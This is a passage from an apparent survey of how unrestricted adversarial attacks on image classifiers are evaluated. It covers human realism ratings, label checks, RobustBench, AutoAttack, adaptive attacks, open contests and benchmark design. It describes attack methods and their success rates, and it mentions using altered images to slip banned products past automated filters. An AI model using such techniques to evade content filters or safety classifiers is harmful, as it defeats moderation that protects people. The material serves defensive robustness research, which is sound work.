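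Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests that attacks that fool the model more often produce images that people rate as less real, although the paper concludes that the two do not correlate. The rank correlation between success rate and human rating is −0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish this, but the pattern fits the conflict between effectiveness and realism that attack designers describe. Within a single attack, however, images that also fooled more of four other networks looked about as real as the rest, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08.

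A seventh study, with another 50 participants, tested a transfer attack related to the winner of a 2021 competition. The attack crafts images on several other networks and looks for the smallest change that works. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the robust ResNet-50. They averaged −0.518 and also failed the equivalence test.

SCOOTER was a hard test for the attacks. Participants had just learned what modifications look like, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, so they probably looked more closely than someone scrolling through a website would. The robust target may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would require, as Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge. The test also compares averages, so an attack can fail even if some of its images pass for real, and an attacker could use only those images.

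### What SCOOTER leaves open about labels

SCOOTER's participants never chose labels, so the study does not show whether its images meet Fazlija and colleagues' own definition. This matters most for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in an abstract form. Four networks without adversarial training, three of them transformers, classified only 27% to 36% of the ACA images correctly, compared with about 99% of the originals. Either the attack transfers extremely well or many of the images no longer show their object clearly, and testing more classifiers would not show which.

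A Swin-L transformer still classified 91.4% of NCF's images correctly, and a ViT-B 91.6%, so most of the objects must remain recognisable despite their strange colours. NCF seems to preserve the class, but most viewers don't think its images show the same item as the originals, and the images are obviously modified.

### GPT-4o and image metrics as substitutes for people

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt based on the instructions given to participants and asked it to rate each image separately. Rating 2,966 images this way costs about $4.90.

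GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from four of the attacks. Negative ratings fell to 61.4% for ACA and 29.5% for AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was on the real side of the scale, while the average human rating was on the modified side. GPT-4o therefore detected the attacks that people notice most easily but missed the one that is hardest to notice. It is good enough for a first screen, since an attack that it flags consistently is probably visible to people too, but an attack that it passes still needs human raters. More capable models have appeared since, and these scores are a poor guide to their performance.

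Automatic image metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks on eight metrics and added up the ranks. NCF, which people found the most obviously modified, came first by a wide margin, while AdvPP and ACA came last. One metric, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and the spread of a network's internal features across two sets of images. NCF's images had a distance of 147 from the real photographs, and AdvPP's had 1,865.

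Sample size probably explains part of this reversal. Estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high when there are few images, and Fazlija and colleagues used every successful image from each attack, which was about 2,700 for NCF but only about 240 for AdvPP. Across the six attacks, the distance is generally larger when there are fewer images.

Metrics that score each image against its original avoid this problem, but they didn't match human ratings well either. Fazlija and colleagues compared fifteen of them, including LPIPS, with the human ratings. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* reports a similar mismatch for image similarity computed from CLIP's internal features. By this measure, NCF's images were the closest to the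 originals of any attack tested, though people had given NCF the lowest score for showing the same item.

### Checking labels without people

An attack that transfers well may fool both the target and a second network used to check the labels, so the check would reject the images that transfer best. Hu and colleagues point out that relying on a model such as CLIP limits a benchmark to images on which that model is robust.

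They propose that the attacker submit each adversarial image $x_i'$ together with a similar, harmless image $e_i$ as evidence that the picture still fits its description. The relative success rate counts only the pairs whose harmless image the classifier $f$ gets right:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{rel} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i') \text{ is wrong and } f(e_i) \text{ is right}\}}{\#\{i : f(e_i) \text{ is right}\}}.$$

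If the classifier gets 80 of 100 harmless images right and misclassifies the adversarial partners of 48 of those 80, the rate is 60%. A second score, such as LPIPS, measures how similar the two images in each pair are. Judging whether two pictures look alike is easier than judging what they show, and it relies less on the high-level features that an attack can corrupt. However, two similar images can still have different labels, because a small change in the right place can alter the species of a shark. Hu and colleagues assume that the attack generator has no incentive to make such changes.

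Hu and colleagues also use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to group similar ImageNet classes under broader terms. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer falls outside the correct group, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark would no longer count. With images made using a ResNet-50, the relative success rate of MI-FGSM, a pixel attack, was 41.5% with the original labels and 22.8% with the broader ones. The rates for Hu and colleagues' own attack were 62.0% and 47.9%. Another attack, VENOM, had a rate of about 34% to 35% with both sets of labels. The text prompts also differed between the two tests, so the labels may not fully explain the drops.

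Attacks that add something to a picture, such as a logo or text, allow a simpler check. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the model still classifies the image correctly once the added artifact is removed. An artifact that works only by covering the object therefore does not count. This check cannot be used on recoloured pictures or pictures redrawn by a diffusion model, because they have no separate part to remove.

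### Whether a visible change voids the attack

If an attack has to escape human notice, SCOOTER's results count heavily against all six attacks. If a moderator reviewed each picture before a website published it, an NCF image would fool the classifier, but the moderator would reject it. By this standard, the high error rates that NCF and ACA cause in defended classifiers greatly overstate the danger. Nobody can calculate the corrected rates from SCOOTER's averages, though, because a mean rating does not give the share of images that people accept as real.

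This reading also makes adversarial training look better, since AdvPP, the least noticeable white-box attack, fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 8.1% of images. But Fazlija and colleagues drew one AdvPP sample per picture. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* used the same method, drew ten samples per picture and kept the best, and got an ordinary ResNet-50 to predict a chosen wrong label 59.2% of the time. Some of the difference is because the ordinary network is less robust, but an attacker who drew more samples per picture could surely improve on 8.1%.

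If an attack image only has to keep its label, a classifier's mistake counts even when the changes are visible. Someone trying to get a picture of a banned product past an automatic filter doesn't care that the product has turned green, as long as buyers still recognise it. Brown and colleagues' contest uses this standard. Under it, almost all of NCF's 92.2% counts, assuming that people recognise the objects in its images about as well as the transformers do.

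The label-only reading, which requires attack images to keep their true label but not to look real, is better for judging a classifier. A network that can't recognise a bird in odd colours has the same flaw whether or not a person would notice the colours. A defender who can count on human review may reasonably apply the stricter test, which also requires the images to look real.

### Correcting a success rate for invalid images

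Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 60 of them. The apparent attack success rate is 60%, and the robust accuracy is 40%. Human judges reject 15 of the 60 images because these no longer show the labelled object, which leaves 45 valid successes.

The attack's success rate is $45/100 = 45\%$ if the 15 rejected images count as failed attempts, and $45/85 \approx 53\%$ if they are excluded. The first rate measures how often the attack produces a valid image that fools the classifier. The second measures how often valid images fool the classifier, but only if the 40 images that failed to fool it are all valid, so judges should check those too. If they also rejected a quarter of the 40, the second rate would be $45/(45+30) = 60\%$, the same as before any images were rejected.

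A rejected image is not evidence that the defence held, because a milder change to the same picture might have fooled the classifier and kept the label. With a better attack, the number of valid successes could be anywhere from 45 to the original 60, or higher.

Judges also make mistakes. In the human check of ImageNet-UA, the majority vote was wrong for 4.6% of clean images. If the judges in this example would reject 5% of the unattacked originals, the attack accounts for only about 20 points of the 25% rejection rate, or 12 of the 15 rejected images. With only 60 images, the 25% rejection rate also has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the number of valid successes could plausibly be from 38 to 52.

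The correction can also change which of two defences looks better. Suppose a second defence has 50 apparent failures and the judges reject two of them. It has fewer failures than the first defence before the correction (50 against 60) but more afterwards (48 against 45). This could easily happen, because a defence that withstands moderate changes leads the attacker to try drastic ones, which are more likely to leave an image that no longer fits its label.

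## Fixed test suites, adaptive attacks and open contests

Removing invalid images or changing the attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Some researchers therefore want to test every defence against the same attacks. Others want a new attack designed for each defence, or a contest in which anyone may try to break it. Fixed suites have made scores comparable, and custom attacks have exposed many false claims. The most ambitious open contest apparently never got past its warm-up, although such a contest seems the natural way to test defences against unrestricted attacks.

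### The same attacks for every defence

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and say it is often unclear which defences in them work. Their leaderboard, also called RobustBench, uses the same distance limit and the same attack, AutoAttack, for every model tested on a given dataset.

The choice of attack can change a model's measured accuracy as much as years of research can. In an example that Croce and colleagues supply with their software, a CIFAR-10 model is 58% accurate under plain PGD and 52% accurate under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. This six-point gap is larger than the gain from the best listed model of 2020 (65.87%) to the best of 2023 (71.07%), although the example uses only 50 images, so the gap is just three images.

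AutoAttack runs its three white-box attacks and its query attack in turn, each only on the images that the model still gets right. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack $A_k$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{k}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(A_k(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

Averaging over the attacks instead would hide weaknesses. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different 40 of 100 images, its average accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy against an attacker who tries both is only 20%. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

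AutoAttack is reliable only on some kinds of defence, and RobustBench accepts only those. It excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, and classifiers whose gradients are zero, such as those that round the colour values. Randomness also makes it unclear how to define robust accuracy. Purifiers, for example, have been scored in different ways.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences. Results on purification defences support their caution. For example, CLIPure, which optimises the image's CLIP representation rather than the image itself, lost all its reported accuracy under AutoAttack once Wesego and Rooshenas corrected the gradient.

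AutoAttack can give misleading results even for a permitted model, so the software flags results that may be unreliable. One warning sign is a query attack that does better than the white-box attacks, since an attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well. For one model on the leaderboard, the query attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran the query attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

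Better attacks have probably also changed which models lead RobustBench. In July 2026, Bunzel reported that the highest AutoAttack scores on RobustBench were 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet. RobustBench's model lists include two models made with MeanSparse, a 2024 method, that have the same clean accuracies as those leaders but robust accuracies of only 73.10% and 58.92%. They are almost certainly the same models. RobustBench also records results from outside attacks when these are lower than AutoAttack's, which would explain the difference.

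By the lower figures, Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%, according to Croce and colleagues. A different Swin-L transformer leads on ImageNet with 59.68%, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *RobustBench* list.

RobustBench covers L-infinity and L2 attacks and common corruptions such as noise and fog, but no unrestricted attacks. A highly ranked model may do poorly even on fog. In another example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, while three L-infinity-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over all the corruptions. ImageNet-UA is a fixed suite of attacks outside the pixel norms, and like RobustBench it measures robustness only to the attacks it contains.

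### A new attack for each defence

Someone who proposes a defence claims that no attack within the threat model will succeed. Passing a list of known attacks is weak evidence for that, because the defender could design the defence around those attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to try seriously to break their own defence with an attack that targets whatever is new in it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds some simple checks. A tester should run each attack until more steps no longer help, and should raise the distance limit until accuracy reaches zero. The paper also recommends reporting the worst result on each image across all attacks, as AutoAttack does, and publishing code and model weights so that others can repeat the test.

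In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the defences' proponents had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. A suite like AutoAttack can't replace that work, but it can filter out weaker claims of robustness first.

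Adaptive attacks are hard to use for ranking defences, because scores are not comparable when the attackers differed in skill and patience, and a defence may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive evaluations are very useful but time-consuming, and cannot be standardised "by definition". Croce and colleagues describe an earlier site, RobustML, which collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to test them, but the volunteers did so too rarely for the site to give an up-to-date picture.

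Attackers make mistakes too. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Carlini, Tramèr and others re-evaluated it and found that its randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradients. The first version of their paper had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large. At a nominal limit of 8/255, that would allow changes of 80/255, which is a different threat model. The first set of numbers was therefore wrong, but the corrected attack still removed most of the defence's reported robustness.

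An error like this makes the attack look stronger than it is, whereas testers have usually looked for errors that make the defence look stronger, such as a broken gradient. It is easy to catch if the attacker publishes the final images, because anyone can then measure how far they are from the originals. AutoAttack prints the largest change it made, which is 0.03137 (8/255) in Croce and colleagues' example. A tenfold error would have shown up as 0.31.

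### The bird-or-bicycle challenge

Nobody can list in advance everything an unrestricted attacker might do. A contest doesn't need such a list, because it gives outsiders a reason to look for weaknesses the defender didn't think of, and human judges can decide whether each image is valid. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that an earlier contest, in 2017, had more than 100 teams in its final round and that the winning defence was 95% accurate on all the attack images submitted. But the attackers did not have access to the defences, and the contest stopped on a fixed date, so nobody had to show that the winning defence would survive a targeted attack.

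The challenge that Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2018 took both of these advantages away from the defender. Attackers would get the complete model, its weights and its training code, and the contest would have no end date. In return, the task of telling birds from bicycles was about as easy as image classification gets. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) says the organisers wanted to make it as easy as possible for defenders.

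The rules, as Brown and colleagues set them out, worked like this:

- **Abstention.** To stop a model from always declining to answer, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures.
- **Judging.** At least three people would look at each attack image, and one doubtful judge was enough to reject it. The object had to be real, whole and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture.
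- **Breaking a defence.** A single valid image that the model confidently mislabelled was enough.
- **Winning.** The organisers would put a small bounty on the most promising defences every few weeks. The first of these to survive for 90 days would win half the prize fund, and the other half was for attackers.

New defences also had to withstand every attack image from earlier rounds, so the test would get harder over time. Attackers could submit at most ten images a day, but this would hardly have limited them, because they had the whole model on their own computers and could search through millions of images and submit only one that worked.

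Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One shifted and rotated the pictures, and two stayed close to the original in pixel distance and used only the model's outputs. SPSA estimates gradients from the output probabilities, while the boundary attack follows the edge between two labels. The project's page on GitHub gives these accuracies, in per cent, when the model may decline to answer on a fifth of the images:

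| Defence | Submitted | Clean | Common corruptions | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on the contest's extra images | October 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial training with a local linearity penalty | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

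The perfect score in the last row, from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, is less impressive than it looks, because Brown and colleagues had described a trivial defence that completely stops both pixel-distance attacks. It adds a little random noise to the image and reports each answer as 0 or 1 instead of a probability. The noise keeps moving the edge that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding hides the small changes in probability that SPSA measures. Qin and Uesato's published model relied on adversarial training, which is a more serious defence, but the warm-up results on those attacks could not distinguish it from the trivial one. The organisers therefore wanted a contest with live attackers.

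The contest apparently never opened, and there is no sign of a bounty or a prize. According to an April 2020 status notice preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Qin's team claimed to have solved the warm-up, and the organisers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full version. As of December 2025, Brown and colleagues' repository had not been updated since September 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* lists questions from two visitors, one asking whether the contest had been abandoned and the other asking about its status.

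The cost may be part of the reason, since the contest needed judges, a review board and prize money for as long as it ran. It would also have ranked defences poorly. Given how the best defences have done since, attackers would probably have broken every model within a week, and a model with one confident mistake would then have looked no better than a model with thousands.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

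A 2021 contest on unrestricted attacks scored only the attackers. Chen, Mao and colleagues organised it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and describe it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021). They chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages.

In the first two stages, a formula scored the images that teams submitted. The targets were three ordinary networks at a time, with padding and blurring as a light defence. With $a$ for the attack success rate, $F$ for the Fréchet distance between the attacked and clean images (at most 200), and $\ell$ for LPIPS clipped to between 0.2 and 0.7, the score was

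$$100 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{1 - \frac{F}{200}} \cdot \sqrt{1 - 2(\ell - 0.2)}.$$

An attack with 80% success, a Fréchet distance of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score about 62. At an LPIPS of 0.7, the score is zero no matter how many images the model misclassifies. Chen, Mao and colleagues included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet, but it also penalises any large change to the photograph.

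In the last stage, the organisers ran the finalists' programs on 5,000 images that the teams had never seen. Five people compared each successful image with its original. The image scored nothing if most of them thought its meaning had changed, and otherwise up to one point depending on their average rating of its quality. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points.

The table lists the top five. Some of the final success rates and quality ratings are calculated from the published scores. Quality is rated out of 5, and images whose meaning changed score zero.

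| Team | What the attack changes | Final success rate (%) | Average quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | pixels, by the smallest L-infinity limit that seems to work | about 78 | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | strengths of the image's frequencies | about 90 or more | 2.3 or less | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | pixels, with penalties on LPIPS and squared error | not given | not given | 1,861 |
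| Advers | pixels, by up to 32/255 | 95.5 | 1.9 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | pixels, by up to 16/255 | 78.4 | 2.3 | 1,805 |

The winners fooled the target on fewer images than Advers did but distorted the images less. For each image, they tried perturbation limits from 4/255 up to 64/255, attacking one group of eight networks and testing the result on a second group. They stopped once the second group assigned the true label a probability below 1%. Chen, Mao and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to the quality of its images, but judging by the figures, its high success rate in the last stage seems to have contributed more.

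The organisers wanted large, visible changes that leave the meaning intact, yet three of the five best teams used ordinary pixel attacks under an L-infinity limit. No team recoloured a shirt or generated a new picture. The Advers team said it had tried many methods and picked the L-infinity attack because it got a higher machine score. The rules set no limit on the changes, but the human stage also favoured small ones, because its top quality rating was for an image that looked basically the same as the original.

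The competition also shows how much an attack's success depends on the target model. A related attack later fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the SCOOTER study on only 3.6% of images. The number of participants is uncertain. The organisers counted about a hundred teams, but the winners' follow-up paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), says they came first out of 1,559. The larger figure may include teams that registered but never submitted.

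Similar contests continue with other targets. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes one on models that drive cars, held at a workshop at the same conference. Teams had to explain their attacks in a technical report, and the teams in third and seventh place lost their rank because they didn't submit one. This rule makes it easier to find mistakes like the one in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" paper.

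### Slow progress on the easier problem

Some of the people behind these tests doubt that the field is making progress. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025), whose co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, points out that small perturbations were supposed to be the simple case. The attacker wants a wrong label, the limit is a number such as 8/255, and the measure is accuracy on a test set. The paper argues that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. RobustBench's figures mostly support this. The best listed CIFAR-10 model from 2019 has 59.53% robust accuracy and the best from 2024 has 73.71%, which is real but slow progress and still far from a solution.

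Their main worry is about language models, where it is harder to define a successful attack, limit the attacker and find the worst inputs automatically. Unrestricted attacks on image classifiers share only some of these problems. A wrong label is still easy to detect, and attackers can still use gradients to guide their search. But the attacker is no longer limited, and people have to decide which images count as valid.

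Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that researchers have moved from artificial problems to the real one, which was always going to be messier. They grant that showing an attack on a vaguely defined system can be worthwhile when the possible harm is clear. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, because researchers can measure progress on them. If the field can't solve those, they see little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

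An unrestricted attacker may also make small changes, so an image classifier that has to answer every time can't be more robust to unrestricted attacks than it is to small perturbations that keep the label. Apart from images that no longer fit their label after the perturbation, the best CIFAR-10 model on that list can therefore be at most 73.71% accurate against an unrestricted white-box attacker. Only a model that may decline to answer, as in the bird-or-bicycle challenge, could avoid mistakes on the rest.

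## What a benchmark for unrestricted attacks should measure and report

No existing test suite seems to have every feature that the evidence supports including. RobustBench gives comparable scores but has no unrestricted attacks, ImageNet-UA has no attacks designed for particular defences, and SCOOTER compares attacks instead of defences. Still, the mistakes that inflated earlier scores show fairly clearly what a better benchmark would need.

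| Part of the benchmark | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | comparing defences that faced different attackers | the scores apply only to that attacker |
| Attacks hidden from defenders | tuning a defence to the test | outsiders can't check an attack until the organisers publish it |
| An adaptive attack for each defence | mistaking a blocked gradient for robustness | skilled work that nobody has managed to automate |
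| Human checks on successful images | blaming the classifier when the picture has changed class | about $0.20 per image |
| Outside submissions | relying on the organisers' own skill as attackers | judges, and a way to settle disputes |

### How the five parts would work

The threat model for unrestricted attacks has to specify things that a pixel limit would make unnecessary to state, such as whether the attacker must start from a given photograph and whether viewers may notice the change. It should also state what the defender knew. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "knowledge set" for the attacks that a defender used in building the model. The defender had full knowledge if the test uses exactly those attacks, partial knowledge if the two sets only overlap, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. Scores with full knowledge are weak evidence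 of how the model handles new attacks, so they should be reported in a separate column.

The reason to hide a benchmark's test attacks is that a defender can improve on a known attack while getting worse on the rest. In the first version of the ImageNet-UA paper (Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues, 2019), raising the L-infinity training limit from 4/255 to 32/255 raised a ResNet-50's score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered its mean score against six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. ImageNet-UA's attacks are public, and defenders are asked not to train on them. Organisers could instead publish one recolouring, one warping and one diffusion attack for development and keep different ones for the test.

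Whoever writes the adaptive attack should first test it on a defence already known to be broken, as Carlini and colleagues advise. If the attack fails there, its failure against another defence is not evidence that the other defence is robust. A benchmark that accepts only running code and trained weights would save most of the time spent re-implementing defences. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in 2018, re-implementing them took five times as long as attacking them.

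Kaufmann and colleagues paid raters $0.05 per label and collected four labels per image, which comes to $0.20 per image. Smaller checks can also work. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures covered with geometric masks, 25 per difficulty level, and got more than 93% right at every level. They had unlimited time and only ten very different classes, so a check like this would catch ruined pictures but would miss a change from one breed of terrier to another.

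Outside attackers matter because few researchers retest other people's defences. Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing a defence. Brown and colleagues' contest had sensible rules, such as letting defenders appeal the judges' decisions, but a single confident mistake would have eliminated a model. A better rule would count each valid outside image against only the photograph it came from. With 1,000 test photographs, each such image would lower the score by at most 0.1 points, so the benchmark could accept images from many attackers and still rank the defences. Images made from scratch have no original photograph, so they would need a separate list.

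Well-known defences will attract more attackers, which makes them look worse than obscure ones. Organisers can reduce this bias by running every successful outside attack against all the other defences.

### Crossing defences with backbones

On a leaderboard, two entries usually differ in backbone, training data and defence all at once, so nobody can tell which of these made the difference. A crossed comparison puts every defence on the same two backbones and includes each backbone without a defence:

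| Defence | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $C_0$ | $T_0$ |
| Adversarial training | $C_1$ | $T_1$ |
| Blurring or JPEG | $C_2$ | $T_2$ |
| Diffusion purification | $C_3$ | $T_3$ |
| Adversarial training and purification | $C_4$ | $T_4$ |

Each entry stands for accuracy under the same kinds of attack, adapted to that system. The ten systems need only four trained networks, because cleaning the input leaves the classifier unchanged. Subtracting one entry from another then answers questions that a leaderboard can't:

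| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does purification help at all? | $C_3 - C_0$ and $T_3 - T_0$ |
| Is the transformer more robust without a defence? | $T_0 - C_0$ |
| Does purification add anything to adversarial training? | $C_4 - C_1$ and $T_4 - T_1$ |
| Does adversarial training help the transformer more? | $(T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$ |

The undefended controls are worth the extra work. Croce and colleagues found that four of nine test-time defences made their classifiers slightly worse, which they could see only because they also attacked each classifier without its defence.

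The existing evidence is weakest on the last question in the table. On ImageNet-UA, an adversarially trained ViT-base leads an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base by 3.5 points. An ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size averages 9.7%, so adversarial training added 12.6 points. If an ordinary ViT-base trained on the same data also scored 9.7%, the whole lead would come from adversarial training helping the transformer more, whereas a score of 13.2% would mean that it helped both equally.

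The two backbones should match in size, training data and clean accuracy before any defence is added. A difference in size can bias the comparison, possibly in favour of the smaller network. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that smaller ResNets generally did better than larger ones across many kinds of attack, although earlier work on single pixel norms had found that larger networks could be more robust. Clean accuracy will differ again once the defences are in place, and the benchmark should report that difference, because equalising the accuracies would mean weakening the better system.

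Matching the training is harder. According to Liu and colleagues, the aligned settings in Tang and colleagues' comparison of 49 architectures produced weaker models than the best available. Giving both backbones the same tuning budget, instead of the same recipe, would probably be fairer. Any claim about convolutional networks or transformers in general is shaky if it rests on one ConvNeXt and one ViT. Adding a second network of each kind would help, but it would roughly double the computation.

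### Average or worst case

Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under each of three attacks. Its average is 60%, and so is its accuracy under the most damaging single attack. But an attacker who may use any of the three succeeds on every image that at least one of them breaks. If all three break the same 40 images out of 100, accuracy stays at 60%. If they overlap as little as possible, they break all 100 and accuracy is 0%. If the failures are independent, it is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. For attacks with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the worst-case accuracy $W$ satisfies

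$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-a_k)\Big) \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min_k a_k.$$

The published averages therefore don't determine the worst case, and researchers have to compute it image by image.

The gap is large even among pixel attacks. For ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points below the L-infinity score, while worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. With more varied attacks, the two measures can rank different defences first. *MultiRobustBench* ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 CIFAR-10 defences, and divided each accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack. The best average was 67.76 out of 100, from a model with 88.9% clean accuracy. The best score under a defence's most damaging attack was 3.30, from a different model with 72.5% clean accuracy. Longer perceptual training raised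 the average but lowered the worst case.

Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately chose the average. They treat their eight attacks as representative of the attackers a system might meet, so the average estimates accuracy against an attacker drawn at random. The average can also reflect progress that the worst case misses. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2% on ImageNet-UA and an ordinary ResNet-50 averages 1.6%, but both score 0.0% under the JPEG attack, so their worst-case scores are equal. Another drawback of the worst-case score is that adding attacks can lower it but never raise it.

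The opposing argument is that attackers don't pick their methods at random. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) considers the worst case and compositions, where the attacker applies several changes to one image, more realistic for security. For example, an attacker could recolour a shirt and then warp it, and a classifier that labels the image correctly after either change alone may get it wrong after both.

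For a benchmark meant to describe security, the worst case should be the main score, with the average and the separate attacks beside it. Let $m_{ik}$ be 1 if the model mislabels version $k$ of photograph $i$, and $v_{ik}$ be 1 if the judges accept that version as valid. With the unaltered photograph as version 0, the score over $n$ photographs is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\,\big(1 - v_{ik}\,m_{ik}\big).$$

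This counts rejected images as failed attempts. It also requires fewer labels, because judges can stop at the first valid success for each photograph. Testing ten systems on 1,000 photographs would cost about $2,000 if each photograph needed one check. But judges who see several versions of a photograph have several chances to accept an invalid one by mistake.

The strength of each attack needs the same care as the choice of attacks. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, an L2-trained model seemed to resist warping as long as the warps were small, and larger ones showed that it did not. That version averaged each attack over six strengths and divided by the accuracies that adversarial training against the same attack could reach:

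$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

If a model averages 20% accuracy against an attack and a model adversarially trained on that attack averages 40%, the first model scores 50. Dividing by the trained model's accuracy stops easy attacks from dominating the total, but it requires adversarial training on every attack in the suite, which is hardly practical for diffusion attacks. Plotting accuracy against each attack's own strength setting takes less compute and gives more information.

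### How many images

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has an approximate 95% interval of

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 256 images and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 1,000 images it is 3 points, and with 5,000 it is 1.4. The formula for this margin is unreliable when the score is near zero. If a model gets none of 256 attacked images right, its true accuracy could still be about 1%.

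The difference between two defences' scores is less certain than either score alone, unless both defences are tested on versions of the same photographs. Suppose that, out of 256 photographs, only defence A withstands the attack on 30 and only defence B does on 14. A leads by 16 photographs, or 6.3 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so the lead could be luck. Using only the 44 photographs on which the defences differ gives a margin of 5 points, so the lead is probably real. Benchmarks should therefore publish results for each photograph.

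Comparing how much adversarial training helps two backbones requires four scores, one for each backbone with and without the training. With 1,000 images and accuracies near 50%, the margin of error for this comparison is about 6 points, before any reduction from testing the models on the same images. Establishing a small difference would therefore take several thousand photographs.

### Models that may decline to answer

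Some defences refuse to label suspicious images. Coverage is the share of images that a model does label, and accuracy means little without it. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 attacked images. The first labels all of them and gets 60 right. The second declines 50, gets 45 right and gets 5 wrong. The second is right on 90% of the images it labels and makes 5 mistakes instead of 40, but it gives fewer correct answers. Which model is better depends on the use. An upload filter can send doubtful images to a human reviewer, but a self-driving car may not have time for human review.

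The benchmark should report the shares of images that the model classifies correctly, misclassifies and refuses to classify, and it should fix the threshold for refusing before the attack begins. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a curve showing how clean accuracy changes with that threshold. Brown and colleagues require a model to classify 80% of clean images correctly, but a model could meet that requirement and still refuse every attacked image.

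The undefended controls also need the option to abstain. Any classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, so if a new defence beats an ordinary network only because it may abstain, the result is weak evidence for the defence. The threat model should specify whether forcing an abstention counts as a successful attack.

### Randomness and compute

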